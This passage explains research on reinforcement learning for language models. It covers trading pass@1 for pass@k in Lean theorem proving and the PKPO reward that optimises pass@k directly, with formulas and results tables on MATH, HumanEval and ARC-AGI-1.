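Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on formal proofs, where Lean checks every step, so a model can't get credit for a lucky final answer. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, and trained it on about 10,000 theorems known to be provable. They held back 200 for testing and sampled 256 proofs for each.

The curves crossed here as well. The GRPO model started far ahead of the base model, but the base model overtook it at k = 16. The model trained with α = 0.25 beat the base model at every k and had the best pass@256 of any method, though no model was best at every k. Models with α of 0.75 or more led the base model until it matched or passed them at large k. The model with α = 0.999 was generally better than the GRPO model along the whole curve.

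With 200 test theorems, each theorem accounts for half a percentage point of pass@256, so a small gap between two curves at large k may be due to a few theorems.

The researchers also tracked how individual theorems moved between easy, medium and hard, based on how often each model proved them. GRPO and α = 0.999 turned many medium and hard theorems into easy ones, but many hard ones became unsolved. With α = 0.25, fewer theorems became easier, but only three became unsolved. GRPO with a strong penalty for diverging from the base model gave similar results, so this simpler method also preserves coverage, though α = 0.25 had higher pass@k.

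Finally, they measured the variety of the proofs by counting which tactics (commands that transform a goal) and which premises (earlier theorems) each model used. Across models, more variety was associated with a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1. The gain from pass@1 to pass@256 therefore rose with diversity in this experiment, as Verine and colleagues assumed. This relationship is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single setting, α, affected all three quantities. The counts also included tactics and premises from failed proofs.

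### Training on pass@k itself

A developer who plans to draw k samples can train for pass@k directly instead of changing the divergence. Ordinary RLVR rewards each correct answer equally, which optimises pass@1. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) derives the PKPO reward, which optimises pass@k.

Suppose that training draws n answers to a problem and c of them are correct. Their first version of the reward is

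k/n for a correct answer  
(k/n) · [ 1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1) ] for a wrong answer

The bracketed term is the probability that k − 1 other randomly chosen answers include a correct one. A wrong answer can still receive some reward because a group that contains it can succeed. Averaged over many batches, training on these rewards changes the model in exactly the direction that raises pass@k fastest.

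In their experiments, they subtracted what each group would have achieved without the answer being scored, which makes the training signal less noisy. A wrong answer then earns nothing, and a correct one earns (k/n) · C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1), because it gets credit only from groups in which no other answer is correct. With 16 answers per problem, each correct answer earns the following.

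| Correct answers out of 16 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (plain reward) | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| k = 4 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.121 | 0.031 |
| k = 8 | 0.500 | 0.267 | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| k = 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 8, a problem's only success counts eight times as much as under the plain reward, and a problem the model solves half the time barely counts. Training therefore shifts towards problems the model rarely solves. At k = 16, only problems with exactly one success provide any signal, which makes training noisier. An earlier method with k fixed at the number of answers had this weakness, and in the tests it did worse than PKPO with k = 8, even at pass@16.

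Walder and Karkhanis trained two open models and tested them on held-out problems. They used the easy part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

| Model and test | Pass@1, plain reward | Pass@1, k = 8 | Pass@16, plain reward | Pass@16, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
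| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

On MATH and HumanEval, the pass@8 reward lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. The smaller differences are uncertain. Each extra independent sample should add less to pass@k than the one before, but Llama's HumanEval score with the plain reward rose by 0.07 points from k = 1 to k = 2 and by 1.77 from k = 2 to k = 4, which noise of a point or two would explain.

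On the puzzles, pass@1 rose as well, by more than 20 points. Training with the plain reward had stalled because the models solved too few puzzles to learn much from. With k = 8, the Gemma model found a correct answer at least once during training for 84% of the puzzles, compared with 12% under the plain reward.

The loss of pass@1 on the other tasks may be avoidable. In one run, Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and with k = 1 afterwards. The final model matched the one trained with the plain reward on pass@1 and beat it at every larger k.

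A related method, Pass@k Training, also bases the reward on groups of answers instead of single answers. In the Lean experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues, a version of it raised pass@256 over the base model and left pass@1 largely unchanged, but α = 0.25 did better on both metrics.

None of these group rewards depends on whether two correct answers differ. If a group already contains a correct program, a second one with a new algorithm adds no more reward than a copy of the first. The rewards encourage the model to solve more problems, and any extra variety, such as Le Bronnec and colleagues saw when they trained with PKPO, is a side effect.
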